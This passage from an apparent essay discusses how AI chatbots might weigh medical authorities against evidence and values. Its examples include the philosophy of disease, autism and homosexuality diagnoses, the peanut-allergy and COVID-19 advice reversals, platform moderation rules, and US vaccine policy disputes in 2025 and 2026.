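Cooper's account doesn't count teething as a disease, because it is painful but normal and so not bad luck, or poverty, because it is bad luck that doctors can't treat. She compares diseases to weeds. A daisy is a weed in one garden and a flower in another, and the same condition can be a disease in one person and not in another. She cites Oliver Sacks's account of an artist who lost his colour vision after a head injury, came to value his new way of seeing and turned down a treatment.

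She argues, against Boorse and Wakefield, that a disorder needn't involve any failure of an evolved function. Anxious people may have survived better in dangerous surroundings, so a disabling anxiety disorder could come from a mechanism that is working as it evolved to. She grants that such hypotheses are controversial, but thinks her argument needs only that one of them could have been true.

Cooper's own account is hard to apply to conditions that affect a person's judgement. Many people with manic depression enjoy their manic episodes, and Cooper says that what matters is whether they would be better off without the whole condition. But she leaves open how to determine what is good for somebody, and accepts that some patients can't judge it for themselves. If a user has hardly slept for four days and tells a chatbot that he has never felt better, Cooper's three criteria don't determine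 whether the chatbot should believe him.

None of these philosophers treats a manual as the final authority. If Boorse is right, a manual can be wrong about biology, and if Wakefield or Cooper is right, it can also be wrong about harm. A manual would be the final authority only if diseases were whatever doctors treat. Boorse calls this view "medical positivism" and rejects it because doctors prescribe contraceptives without thinking that fertility is a disease, and they recognise many diseases that they can't treat.

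### People react to their diagnoses

While sulfur behaves the same however chemists classify it, people who receive a psychiatric diagnosis learn what it is supposed to involve and may change as a result. Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, calls this the "looping effect" and describes the people whom scientists classify as "moving targets". In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Tsou (2025), people diagnosed with depression may act in line with prevailing stereotypes, for instance by expressing their depression as guilt, and experts may then have to revise their description of the disorder to fit how these people behave.

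Kinds of people can also disappear, on Hacking's view. *Matter comes to matter* suggests the nineteenth-century hysteric as an example.

The events of 1973 fit the pattern rather well, because gay people organised partly in response to their diagnosis and got psychiatrists to change it. The diagnosis of Asperger's disorder gave many adults a name for themselves and a way to find one another, and some of them later disputed that they had a disorder at all.

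Tsou (2007) disputes Hacking's claim about moving targets and argues that researchers can identify schizophrenia and depression by a law-like biological regularity, even though people with these conditions know how they are classified. Both could be partly right, since a condition may have a stable biological basis while its symptoms and the people who seek the diagnosis change. A model therefore needs to keep track of the dates of both its evidence and its labels. A sound 1985 study of autistic children may describe a different group from the people who have the diagnosis now.

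### Label, evidence and value

A model can split any diagnosis into a label, evidence and a value judgement. The label is the official name and criteria, which the manual settles because inclusion in it makes a label official. The evidence covers how the condition usually develops and what helps. A manual can be a good source on this, but other researchers can show that it is wrong. The value judgement is whether the condition, or the way of living that goes with it, is bad. Psychiatrists can report how often patients suffer, which is relevant evidence, but their training gives them no special standing to say whether a life with the condition is worse on the whole.

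The obvious reply is that people need shared labels. Hospitals have to record a diagnosis, insurers require a code before they pay, and courts and benefits offices need criteria that don't vary with each doctor's philosophy. This is a strong argument for deferring to an authority on the label. In Raz's terms, clinics and insurers do better by following a common list than by each writing their own, even when the list is imperfect. The WHO kept a diagnosis of gender incongruence for the same reason.

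An insurer's need for a code isn't evidence that the person given the code is worse off. The ICD-10 guide that Boorse quotes describes a practical classification, adjusted for purposes such as social security statistics. ICD-10 even has a code for a completely normal delivery, so hospitals can record and charge for a birth without calling it a disease.

Values are harder to keep out of the label itself. When the DSM's criteria require "clinically significant" distress or impairment, a clinician has to decide how much is too much, and whether distress caused by other people's hostility should count. An AI model can't remove that judgement, but its answers can make clear that the criteria require one.

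A model could also take this too far and describe every diagnosis as a matter of opinion. Some people with anorexia defend it as a way of life. Anorexia kills many of those who have it, and almost everyone, including most people who have been through it, thinks starving to death is bad. This is still a value judgement, but a chatbot has no reason to present it as an open dispute to someone who is dangerously underweight. Boorse himself remarks that eating is desirable for such a person even when they don't want to eat.

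### Is autism a disorder?

Suppose a woman newly diagnosed with autism asks a chatbot whether autism is a disorder. A good answer could begin, "Officially, yes. The current DSM, published in 2022, lists autism spectrum disorder, and so does ICD-11, which took effect the same year." The dates let her check the claim, and the answer will still be accurate as history if either manual changes. But the official listing tells her very little about how serious autism is. Cooper (2013) observes in *What's special about mental health and disorder?* that the DSM's conditions range from schizophrenia and the dementias to dyslexia and bedwetting.

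The answer could go on: "Autism begins early in development, and genes play a large part in it. Some autistic people need care all their lives and others live independently. Epilepsy and anxiety are more common in autistic people than in others." Studies can support or overturn these claims, whatever the manuals call the condition.

It could then explain the disagreement: "People disagree about whether this means something is wrong with you. On the medical view, autism is an impairment that makes life harder. Supporters of neurodiversity see it as a natural variation, and think much of the difficulty comes from a world designed for other people." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* describes the same division over disability in general. Supporters of the medical model think disabled people are disadvantaged mainly because a natural function has failed,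 while supporters of the social model see disability as a "mere difference" and not a bad one.

To decide whether autism is a disorder, Boorse would ask whether some mental mechanism works less efficiently than is typical, and Wakefield would ask whether any such failure does harm. On Cooper's account, autism could be a disorder in one person and not in another, which may be closest to what many families see. A quieter office might remove most of one person's difficulties, but it won't stop another person's seizures or enable them to speak. The chatbot should say that how much of the disadvantage would remain in better surroundings is partly an empirical question. But people who agree on the answer could still disagree about whether what remains is a defect or a difference, and neither the American Psychiatric Association nor the chatbot has any special authority on that question.

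What she needs also depends on why she asked. If she is filling in a form for disability support, she probably wants only the official label, and a lecture on neurodiversity could leave her unsure whether she qualifies.

### The same answer in 1972

Suppose a gay man had asked a model in 1972 whether homosexuality was a disorder. The label was clear, because the DSM still listed it and the association didn't change its position until the following year. The model could have cited Hooker's study as evidence against the psychoanalysts' theories. It could have added that nobody knew whether homosexuality involved a biological dysfunction, which Cooper thought was still true thirty years later. It could also have said that whether it is bad to love someone of the same sex isn't a medical question.

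That answer is easy to write now, when everyone knows which study to cite. The psychiatric literature of 1972 included a great deal by psychoanalysts and very little by Hooker. A model trained on it that judged the evidence by the number of papers would have reported, as an established finding, that homosexuality was an illness. To do better, it would have had to account for how unrepresentative the psychoanalysts' subjects were, which a careful reader could have recognized at the time.

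The model would also have had to recognise that people disagreed about values. By 1972 it could have learned this from the activists who had addressed the association's meetings. In 1952, when the first DSM appeared, gay people had published much less in their own defence, and many risked losing their jobs if they spoke openly. A model trained on the writing of that year might have competently separated the label from the evidence and still told him that nobody seriously disputed that homosexuality was bad.

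## What happened when health advice was reversed and online platforms had built rules on it?

For about eight years, the AAP's advice on feeding peanuts to babies probably caused more children to develop a dangerous allergy. Values had little to do with the advice, because everybody wanted to prevent the allergy and the only question was how to do it.

### Peanuts

In the 1990s, doctors noticed that food allergy was becoming more common. One study found that parents of patients with peanut allergy were more likely to report that the mother had eaten peanuts in pregnancy and that the child had eaten them early. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* points out that mothers of allergic children may have remembered the peanuts better. A large New Zealand study had also linked early solid food to eczema, which often occurs with food allergy.

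The UK's health department turned these hints into advice in 1998, and the AAP did the same in 2000. The AAP recommended that infants with an allergic parent or sibling eat no peanuts until they were three, and that their mothers avoid nuts while breastfeeding. According to *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy*, this was expert opinion unsupported by clinical trials.

In 2008 the AAP partly reversed its position and advised parents not to delay such foods, but it didn't have enough data to recommend giving peanuts early. The UK withdrew its own advice in 2009. There was already a good clue that avoidance was the wrong approach. *Complementary Feeding*, a review of research on infants' first solid foods, reports that peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the UK as among those in Israel, where babies often eat peanut snacks. The two groups presumably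 had similar ancestry, but their lives differed in other ways too, so a trial was needed to test whether eating peanuts early explained the gap.

In *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (2015), Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues reported the results of the LEAP trial. They randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat or avoid peanuts until the age of five. Those in the peanut-eating group ate about 24 peanuts' worth of protein a week, spread over at least three servings. At five, 3.2% of the children who had eaten peanuts were allergic to them, compared with 17.2% of those who had avoided them, which is one fewer case for every seven children who ate peanuts.

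The families knew which group they were in, but the researchers diagnosed the allergy by feeding the children peanut, so the results depended little on what families reported. The trial excluded infants whose skin tests already showed a strong reaction, so it doesn't support giving peanuts to a baby who is already allergic. A chatbot that passed on the new advice without that exception could endanger a child.

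Guidelines changed quickly after LEAP. An American expert panel published *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* in 2017. Countries still recommended different ages for the first peanut, and *Real-World LEAP Implementation* notes that they also differed on whether high-risk babies should be tested first.

Official American advice changed about two years after the decisive trial, but parents had waited fifteen years for that trial. In the meantime, the share of American children with peanut allergy rose from an estimated 0.4% in 1999 to about 2% in 2010. The AAP's advice can't explain all of that increase, because the AAP issued it in response to allergies that were already rising. In 2001, before it was known that eating peanuts early protects children, a model could still have told parents that the recommendation was expert opinion.

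### Masks and airborne spread

The COVID-19 reversals happened much faster. In the first months of 2020, the WHO and the CDC advised that healthy people didn't need masks in public. Masks were scarce, hospitals needed them, and there was little direct evidence that they helped in everyday settings. But from late January, reports of people passing on the virus before they had symptoms undermined the advice that only the sick should cover their faces. The CDC recommended cloth masks for everyone on 3 April. The WHO advised them for the general public on 5 June, but only where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep apart.

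The WHO took far longer to accept that the virus was airborne. In March 2020 it announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne and spread mainly through droplets, which fall to the ground within a short distance. In July, 239 scientists publicly urged health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO conceded that it might happen in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Nogrady (2024) reports that Soumya Swaminathan, the WHO's chief scientist at the time, later said the evidence had justified announcing airborne spread much earlier. The WHO didn't use the word "airborne" on its public page about transmission until 23 December 2021, 21 months after its denial, according to Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022).

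The delay affected what people did. Nogrady writes that early advice focused more on cleaning surfaces, washing hands and keeping a distance than on masks and ventilation. Some researchers think earlier recognition could have saved lives. That seems likely, but it's hard to say how many, because plenty of governments ignored advice on ventilation even after the WHO gave it.

### Rules built on the advice

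While the advice was changing, large online platforms were using it to decide what people could post. Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, told CNN in 2020 that anything against WHO recommendations "would be a violation of our policy", according to the fact-checking service Gigafact. A YouTube spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, that the company enforced its rules based on "evolving guidance" from the WHO and the CDC.

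The rule named two authorities, the CDC and the WHO, and for two months in 2020 they disagreed about masks. A video posted in May that urged healthy people to wear cloth masks followed the CDC and contradicted the WHO, so a moderator could have justified keeping or removing it. The rule also covered transmission, and under its wording, an engineer who warned that spring that the virus could hang in the air of a stuffy restaurant was spreading misinformation.

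YouTube also listed specific banned claims and had to revise the list. The Post Millennial, another conservative outlet, compared two versions. The earlier one banned the claim that COVID-19 vaccines don't reduce the risk of catching the disease, while the later one banned only the claim that they don't reduce the risk of serious illness or death. The change was reasonable, because the vaccines turned out to protect much better against severe illness than against infection with later variants, but it came too late for anyone whose video YouTube had already removed for saying so.

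Facebook relied mainly on a list of prohibited claims. In February 2021 it added the claims that the coronavirus was man-made and that masks don't prevent its spread, as Michigan Public (2021) reported. According to The Verge, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci pointed out at the time that health agencies had changed their recommendations during the pandemic, so the new rules might apply to the WHO's own older posts.

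On 26 May 2021, after three and a half months, Facebook dropped its ban on claims that Covid-19 was man-made. The company cited "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts, according to AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021). Nobody had shown in the meantime that the virus was man-made. Facebook's mistake was to treat an unproven claim as disproved, and a model can easily do the same when an official body says there is "no evidence" for something.

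### The Oversight Board's opinion

In July 2022, Facebook's owner, Meta, asked the Oversight Board whether to keep removing COVID-19 misinformation or switch to milder measures such as labels. The board is an outside panel that Meta created to review its content decisions. *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, which the board published in April 2023, describes in detail how the removal rule worked.

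When Meta's staff noticed a claim spreading, they asked a health authority, such as the WHO or the CDC, whether it was false and likely to contribute to imminent physical harm. If the authority confirmed both, Meta could add the claim to its list of banned claims, which grew to about 80. Software and moderators then removed matching posts, except for jokes, political opinions, personal stories and questions.

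In one exchange, Meta asked an authority about the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that there was no evidence for it, but mentioned reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in male adolescents and young men. A list of banned claims can't include that kind of qualification. A post warning that the vaccines can harm young men's hearts is close to the truth but resembles the claim Meta asked about.

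Between March 2020 and July 2022, Meta removed 27 million pieces of content and restored 1.3 million of them, just under 5%, on appeal. The true error rate could be higher, because Meta reviewed appeals only when it had the capacity and some people presumably never appealed.

The Board still concluded that Meta should keep removing these claims while the WHO's global emergency lasted, in large part because of speed and scale. Independent fact-checkers never reviewed most of the posts in their queue, and Meta didn't let them check politicians, who were among the prominent sources of false claims. Meta had also tested neutral labels that directed people to official information, but users who saw them all the time encountered about as much misinformation as users who saw none.

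False advice could also be lethal, as when people promoted bleach as a remedy. The Board also cited studies in which online misinformation made people less likely to accept a vaccine. Experts told the Board that misinformation had fallen substantially once the removals began, but Meta had no proper before-and-after comparison. In three weeks of March 2022, COVID-19 posts made up 1 to 2% of views of Facebook posts in the United States, and about 0.1% of those COVID-19 views were of posts that broke the rules. That comes to one or two of every 100,000 views of Facebook posts. The rate could have been this low because the removals had worked very well or because there hadn't been much to remove.

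Meta told the Board that it had changed its position on at least two of about 80 banned claims, one about the virus's origin and one about its death rate. That is a small share, but it includes only the changes Meta had noticed, because Meta hadn't gone back to the health authorities to ask about the rest. The American Civil Liberties Union warned that moderators working at Meta's scale can't reliably distinguish a factual claim from an opinion or an experience, and would remove speech that should be allowed.

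There is less evidence that the rules reduced trust in the platforms or the health authorities. Some North American participants in the Board's consultations feared that inconsistent removals would seem to confirm conspiracy theories. Others told the Board that misinformation was itself destroying trust in health authorities. Both views are plausible, but they aren't measurements of trust.

The rules were easiest to defend for claims such as bleach cures, where the evidence was settled and a believer could die within days. They were hardest to defend for claims about the origin of the virus, which scientists were still investigating and which made little difference to how people should protect themselves. Asian Americans Advancing Justice, an advocacy group, did tell the Board that people were blaming Asian Americans for the virus. That is a serious harm, but medical expertise doesn't help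 a health agency judge whether a ban would reduce it.

The Board wanted Meta to reassess all 80 claims, listen to dissenting scientists and publish a log of changes. It also recommended that "false" should mean false on the best evidence available when Meta last reviewed the rule. Meta accepted the new definition. But the WHO ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, about two weeks after the opinion appeared, and Meta announced in *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* that it would not review the claims one by one. Such a review might have shown how often the authorities had been wrong. Meta kept the rule only for countries that still had an emergency of their own.

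### Where the policies stand

In December 2024, YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* banned harmful content that contradicted the guidance of local health authorities or the WHO. By July 2026, YouTube had removed the WHO from that rule and retired its separate COVID-19 rules. The policy still lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content.

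In the United States, the general rule and the example now conflict. If the CDC counts as the local health authority, a paediatrician who says in a video that vaccines don't cause autism is contradicting its current position on vaccine safety. Read literally, the general rule bans her video, even though the example bans the claim that vaccines do cause autism. YouTube is unlikely to remove the video, but to keep it up, the company has to follow the fixed example or some other authority instead of the one its rule seems to name.

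The November 2026 version of Meta's *Misinformation* policy lists "vaccines cause autism" among the claims the company removes when public health authorities conclude that they are false and likely to lead directly to people refusing vaccines. The policy doesn't specify which authorities, which matters more now that they disagree. For most other false claims, Meta uses notes written by users in the United States and fact-checkers in other countries.

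Meta does not always enforce its rules. In November 2026, The Guardian investigated Crunchy Moms, a Facebook group with nearly half a million members. The newspaper's reporters notified Facebook of more than 50 posts that broke the company's rules, and nearly all of them stayed up, according to a summary posted by Sommer (2026). Meta had also readmitted Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy once led and that the company had banned in 2022. IBTimes UK's *RFK Jr's Former Group Falsely Claims Measles Jab Is Deadlier* (2026) reports that the group falsely claimed the measles vaccine was deadlier than measles, a day before officials confirmed nine deaths in an American outbreak of more than 6,000 cases.

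Meta also makes the opposite error. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (Pinsof and York, 2026) reports that discussing abortion care or prescription medication can be enough for Meta to remove a post or restrict an account.

### Removing speech and speaking

The Guardian's investigation also covered a summary that Meta's AI wrote. A parent in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, where two babies had died of measles that year, asked the Crunchy Moms group whether to vaccinate a toddler. Members replied that children "cannot die of measles", and the AI summarised the replies as calling the vaccine "unnecessary or even harmful". The summary may have accurately described what the members wrote, but Meta's own software produced it, and a parent could easily take it as advice.

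The free-speech objection to the platforms' rules is much weaker when applied to a rule about what a model asserts. A platform that wrongly removes a post silences somebody who had something true to say, but when a model declines to endorse a theory, people who believe it can still publish it. The objection is somewhat stronger if the model refuses to discuss the theory at all, or if people come to rely on a few models for most of what they read.

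In other ways the model's position is harder. A platform can leave up a post that it can't judge, and other users can argue underneath it. A model has to give some reply to the person who asked, usually in private, where nobody else will correct a mistake. Meta's COVID-19 rules allowed people to post the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" because a question isn't a false claim, but a model asked the same question has to answer it.

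A model can also explain in one reply what the authority recommends, how good its evidence is and who disagrees, which neither a ban nor a label can do. Suppose a choir director had asked in May 2020 whether her singers could rehearse indoors if they stood two metres apart. A model under YouTube's rule would have had to rely on the WHO's account of droplets, and might well have said yes. A better answer would have given the WHO's view, then added that some scientists suspected the virus was airborne and that most of the singers at a March rehearsal in Washington state had fallen ill. She could then have moved her rehearsals outdoors, which would have been only a minor inconvenience if the WHO was right.

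Taking a precaution because it seems to have little downside isn't always safe, though. In 2000, keeping peanuts away from babies seemed to be such a precaution, but nobody had tested whether avoidance could itself cause harm, and for the children in the LEAP trial it did. Singing outdoors was a safer precaution because fresh air was very unlikely to make anyone ill, whichever side was right about the virus.

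## Who sets vaccine advice in the United States after the changes of 2025 and 2026?

Until 2025, most American paediatricians worked from one childhood vaccine schedule. By late 2026, a federal judge had restored an older CDC schedule, President Trump wanted a shorter one, the AAP had published its own, and some states were issuing separate advice. A model instructed to follow "official US vaccine advice" would have to choose among them.

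### The system before 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that has advised the CDC on vaccines since 1964. Its work groups, which included people from medical associations, reviewed the research on a vaccine and drafted a recommendation. The full committee debated the draft and voted in public, and the CDC's director then adopted, changed or rejected the committee's recommendation. Choosing a new member usually took about two years and involved an open call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee.

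The CDC's vaccine recommendations came in two strengths. Doctors give a routine vaccine to everyone in the age group unless there is a medical reason not to. Under the weaker form, "shared clinical decision-making", there is no default, and the doctor and family decide case by case. Before 2025, the CDC used the weaker form for only four vaccines, and only for particular groups, such as adults aged 27 to 45 considering the HPV vaccine.

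Congress tied a good deal of money to ACIP's recommendations, as Woodward and Zorn (2026) explain on behalf of the government in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*. Private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends. The Vaccines for Children programme buys from a list that ACIP draws up, and veterans' benefits follow the ACIP schedule. States decide which vaccines children need for school, but many had referred to ACIP in their own laws, for instance on which vaccines a pharmacist may give. An ACIP vote could therefore affect what a family paid even if their paediatrician disagreed with it.

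### From May 2025 to January 2026

On 27 May 2025 Kennedy, without consulting ACIP, ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The CDC dropped the recommendation for pregnant women but kept the vaccine on the children's schedule, under shared decision-making. Models therefore had conflicting guidance on healthy children from the health secretary's directive and the CDC's published schedule.

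On 9 June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, and two days later he named the first replacements. The health department called the dismissals a step to "restore public trust in vaccines". Kennedy argued that the old panel had persistent conflicts of interest and approved vaccines too readily. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern, although ACIP's members already had to declare theirs and abstain from affected votes. The department later removed medical associations from the work groups, calling them "special interest groups".

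The new committee voted in June against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, and in September it moved COVID-19 vaccines to shared decision-making for adults and children.

The CDC rewrote its autism page on 19 November, and Kennedy told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change himself. The page kept its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk, because of an agreement with the senator who chaired the health committee. The new text contradicted the heading. A search tool that returned only the heading would have given a model the opposite of the agency's new position.

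On 5 December the CDC announced that ACIP had voted 8 to 3 to end the routine dose of hepatitis B vaccine at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus, and to let parents decide individually. Supporters of the change pointed out that these babies are at low risk and that several European countries don't vaccinate them at birth. The argument for the routine dose is that tests sometimes miss an infected mother, other people in the household can pass on the virus, and about 90% of babies infected at birth develop a chronic infection.

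On the same day, Trump told the health department to "fast track" a comparison of the American schedule with those of other countries. Exactly a month later, Jim O'Neill, the CDC's acting director, cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11. Vaccines against flu, rotavirus, hepatitis A and B, COVID-19 and meningococcal disease were among those that lost routine status.

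O'Neill wrote that he had relied on talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark and on a "review of peer nations' best practices and the scientific evidence underlying those practices". The government's lawyers later defended shared decision-making as "creating space for a basic dialogue between physician and patient". Comparing countries is reasonable, since rich countries recommend different vaccines. But they also differ in how common a disease is, how much they will pay to prevent it and how reliably their health services find infected mothers, so Denmark's shorter schedule doesn't show that American children would gain nothing from the vaccines it leaves out.

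### The ruling of 16 March 2026

The AAP and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 directive, and they added the later changes to the case as they happened. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Boston suspended most of the changes while the case continues.

| Federal action | Stayed? | Murphy's reason | Did the government appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
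| COVID-19 directive, May 2025 | No | Possibly not a final decision, or already superseded | Nothing to appeal |
| 13 of the 15 appointments to ACIP | Yes | Committee probably not "fairly balanced", as the law requires | Yes |
| Three ACIP votes, 2025 | Yes | An improperly formed committee had voted | No |
| January 2026 schedule | Yes | O'Neill bypassed ACIP and didn't explain why | No |

In the ruling that Woodward and Zorn attached to their motion, Murphy begins his argument about the January schedule with the insurance laws. Congress named ACIP in several of them, which he said would have been pointless if the CDC's director could change the schedule without ACIP. He added that even if the law didn't require ACIP's involvement, an agency can't drop a decades-long practice without giving a reason. The only reason he found in the record was that the president had asked for the change.

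Murphy objected that few of the new committee's members knew much about vaccines. The government replied that they all had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their own fields, which included transplant surgery, psychiatry and emergency medicine. But he counted only six of the fifteen with any meaningful experience of vaccines, and he called the new appointees "distinctly unqualified" for this job. Kennedy had also skipped most of the usual selection process.

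At one hearing Murphy asked whether a court could review the decision if the CDC chose to sponsor lunches where people could catch measles. The government's lawyer said no, because the law left such decisions to the agency. Murphy disagreed. If the lawyer was right, the CDC could keep its practical authority, meaning its full legal power over the schedule, after losing its epistemic authority by giving advice that no doctor should believe.

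The ruling is about procedure. Murphy didn't decide whether any vaccine is safe or whether 17 is a better number than 11, so a model shouldn't cite the ruling as evidence on either point. The ruling is also preliminary, because Murphy found only that the medical groups were likely to win, and they could still lose at a full trial. Newsday quoted a health department spokesman who looked forward to seeing the decision reversed.

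Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) identifies the restored schedule as that of June 2024, because Murphy stayed the 2025 votes along with the January cut. But he did not stay the May 2025 directive, so the official advice on COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children is less clear. A careful model would give the date of the schedule and treat COVID-19 separately. The autism page was not part of the lawsuit, and the ruling didn't affect it.

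### Two presidential orders

Trump issued two executive orders on childhood vaccines in the summer of 2026. The Federal Register published the first, Executive Order 14407, on 3 June. According to Woodward and Zorn, it directed the CDC and ACIP to update the childhood schedule and every federal agency to align with it. ACIP couldn't update the schedule because 13 of its members were suspended, which left too few for a valid vote.

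Trump signed the second order on 10 August, after what Law360 calls a legal setback in *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*. The order recommends fewer vaccines for most children and asks parents and doctors to space out those vaccines. It also calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines instead of the combined MMR shot, though manufacturers stopped selling separate ones in the United States in 2009. Mosbergen (2026) adds in *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* that the order puts pressure on states to weaken their vaccine requirements.

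Neither order changed the schedule by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's Executive Order Means for Childhood Vaccinations*, published three days after the second order, explains that the CDC and ACIP would have to act before the schedule could drop from 17 diseases to 11. The order also provides for a new health department task force to work on federal recommendations, which might bypass the frozen committee. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) nevertheless predicted no immediate or sweeping effect, because the courts had blocked similar actions and states were increasingly separating their policies from federal advice. Murphy had held in March that an agency carrying out a president's order must still follow the law on how agencies make decisions.

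News coverage makes it easy to mistake an ordered change for one that has taken effect. A parent who asks whether Trump has cut the vaccine schedule needs to know that he has ordered a cut but it isn't in effect.

### The appeal, and the position in December 2026

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. Its lawyers argue that appointing someone to an advisory panel isn't the kind of final decision a court can review, because ACIP's recommendations bind nobody until the CDC's director adopts them. They also say Murphy went too far by suspending members he hadn't found unqualified.

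The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case on 6 October. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that some of the three judges had doubts about how Murphy had written his order. David Barron, the chief judge, said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address". The medical groups' lawyer answered that the suspension protected public health. The judges' questions suggest that the government has a real chance of winning this part of the case, although questions at a hearing don't reliably predict the decision.

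Because of the suspension, ACIP had cancelled two meetings by the October hearing and seemed likely to cancel a third. Woodward and Zorn point out that if the FDA licensed a new mRNA flu vaccine, which its advisers were due to discuss in June, nobody could add it to the schedule. This complaint is a little inconsistent with the government's decision to change the schedule without ACIP in January, but after Murphy's ruling it had no obvious alternative. In effect, the court has turned the CDC's schedule into a fixed-content rule. The text was sound when the old committee approved it, and for now there is no working committee to revise it.

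The appeal appears to have been undecided in early December 2026. Whatever the judges decide, the January cut stays suspended for now, because the government didn't appeal that part of the ruling. If the government wins, though, Kennedy could later fill the committee again, and the committee could vote for the shorter schedule itself, which would remove Murphy's main objection to the January version.

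### Where doctors turned

The AAP and the CDC had published a single joint schedule since 1995. On 19 August 2025 the AAP issued its own, which recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, and it released further recommendations on 26 January 2026, as CIDRAP's *Federal judge blocks Kennedy's changes to childhood vaccine policy* reports.

Kennedy called the AAP's August schedule a list of "corporate-friendly vaccine recommendations". The charge has some basis, because the AAP accepts donations from vaccine manufacturers. But most of the schedule matches what the CDC recommended before Kennedy took office, when a different committee reviewed the evidence in public. Kennedy also warned doctors that federal law wouldn't protect them from liability for recommendations that departed from the CDC's list. Murphy agreed that changes to that list affect liability but didn't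 decide how much.

California, Oregon and Washington announced the West Coast Health Alliance in September 2025. Hawaii joined almost immediately, and a group of north-eastern states and New York City set up a similar body that month. California also changed its law. State rules that had followed ACIP's current recommendations now start from those in effect on 1 January 2025, which the state health department can update. This combines the two kinds of rule a developer might write for a model. The dated text protects against a bad federal change, and a named body can still revise it when the evidence changes.

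Insurers also had to decide whose advice to follow. AHIP, their main trade association, said in September 2025 that its members would continue until the end of 2026 to cover every vaccine that ACIP recommended as of September 1, 2025.

Paediatricians who no longer send families to the CDC have to link to the AAP or their state, or write their own vaccine page. A page they write themselves may be excellent, but a model that finds it through search will have trouble distinguishing it from the page of a practice that discourages vaccination, because licensed doctors wrote both and no committee has reviewed either.

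These sources agree more than the politics might suggest. Suppose a mother who has tested negative for hepatitis B asks a chatbot in December 2026 whether her newborn needs the vaccine. The restored CDC schedule and the AAP both recommend a dose at birth. A court has since suspended the December 2025 vote, but a chatbot that learned about the vote in training and couldn't search might still tell her that the CDC leaves the decision to her.

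### What the evidence on vaccines and autism shows

The modern worry about vaccines and autism began in 1998, when the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems. In most cases, the child's parents or doctor linked the problems to the MMR vaccine. The paper had no comparison group, and *The Lancet* retracted it in 2010. Children get their first MMR dose at around the age when parents start to notice signs of autism, so some will show signs soon after it even if the vaccine has no effect. To test for a link, researchers therefore have to compare large numbers of children who had the vaccine with children who didn't.

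| Study | Children | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues, 2002 | 537,303 in Denmark | MMR or no MMR | No increase in autism |
| DeStefano and colleagues, 2013 | 256 with autism and 752 without, in the US | Total exposure to the active ingredients of vaccines | No difference |
| Jain and colleagues, 2015 | 95,727 in the US, all with older siblings | MMR or no MMR, including children whose sibling had autism | No increase in either group |
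| Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 in Denmark | MMR or no MMR | No increase |
| Andersson and colleagues, 2025 | About 1.2 million in Denmark | More or less aluminium from vaccines | No increase |

The 2019 Danish study is precise enough to show that any hidden effect would have to be small. Vaccinated children received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, with a 95% interval from 0.85 to 1.02. At the top of that interval, the vaccine would raise the rate by 2%, or roughly two extra diagnoses for every 10,000 vaccinated children, since about 1% of the children in the study had an autism diagnosis. The data fit no effect, or a slightly lower rate, at least as well.

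None of these studies assigned children to vaccination at random, so other differences between the groups could in principle distort a result. Parents who already see signs of autism in a child may put off vaccination, for example, which would make the vaccine look safer than it is. The study of siblings is useful partly because it allowed a separate analysis of families who already had a child with autism and might be warier of vaccines. A distortion would also have to hide the same harm across studies in different countries using different methods, which is hard to believe.

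The best argument in the CDC's new text is that much of the research covers MMR and thimerosal, while babies receive several other vaccines in their first year. In 2011, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, concluded that it had too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two later studies have narrowed that gap. The 2013 study counted the active ingredients of all the vaccines a child had received. The 2025 Danish study examined aluminium, which those three vaccines contain, but very few children in the study had received none, so it mainly compared higher doses with lower ones. Manufacturers had removed thimerosal from nearly all American childhood vaccines by 2001, and autism diagnoses continued to rise.

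This evidence and the rest of the 40 studies that CIDRAP News counted together show that vaccines don't cause autism. The CDC's sentence that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" is true only in the sense that no study, however large, can rule out an effect too small for it to detect, and in that sense it would be equally true of any common food. Most parents who read the sentence on a government website will think scientists have found reason for concern, and a model that repeats it without the studies' results will mislead them in the same way.

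## When is it reasonable to trust an authority that has changed its mind?

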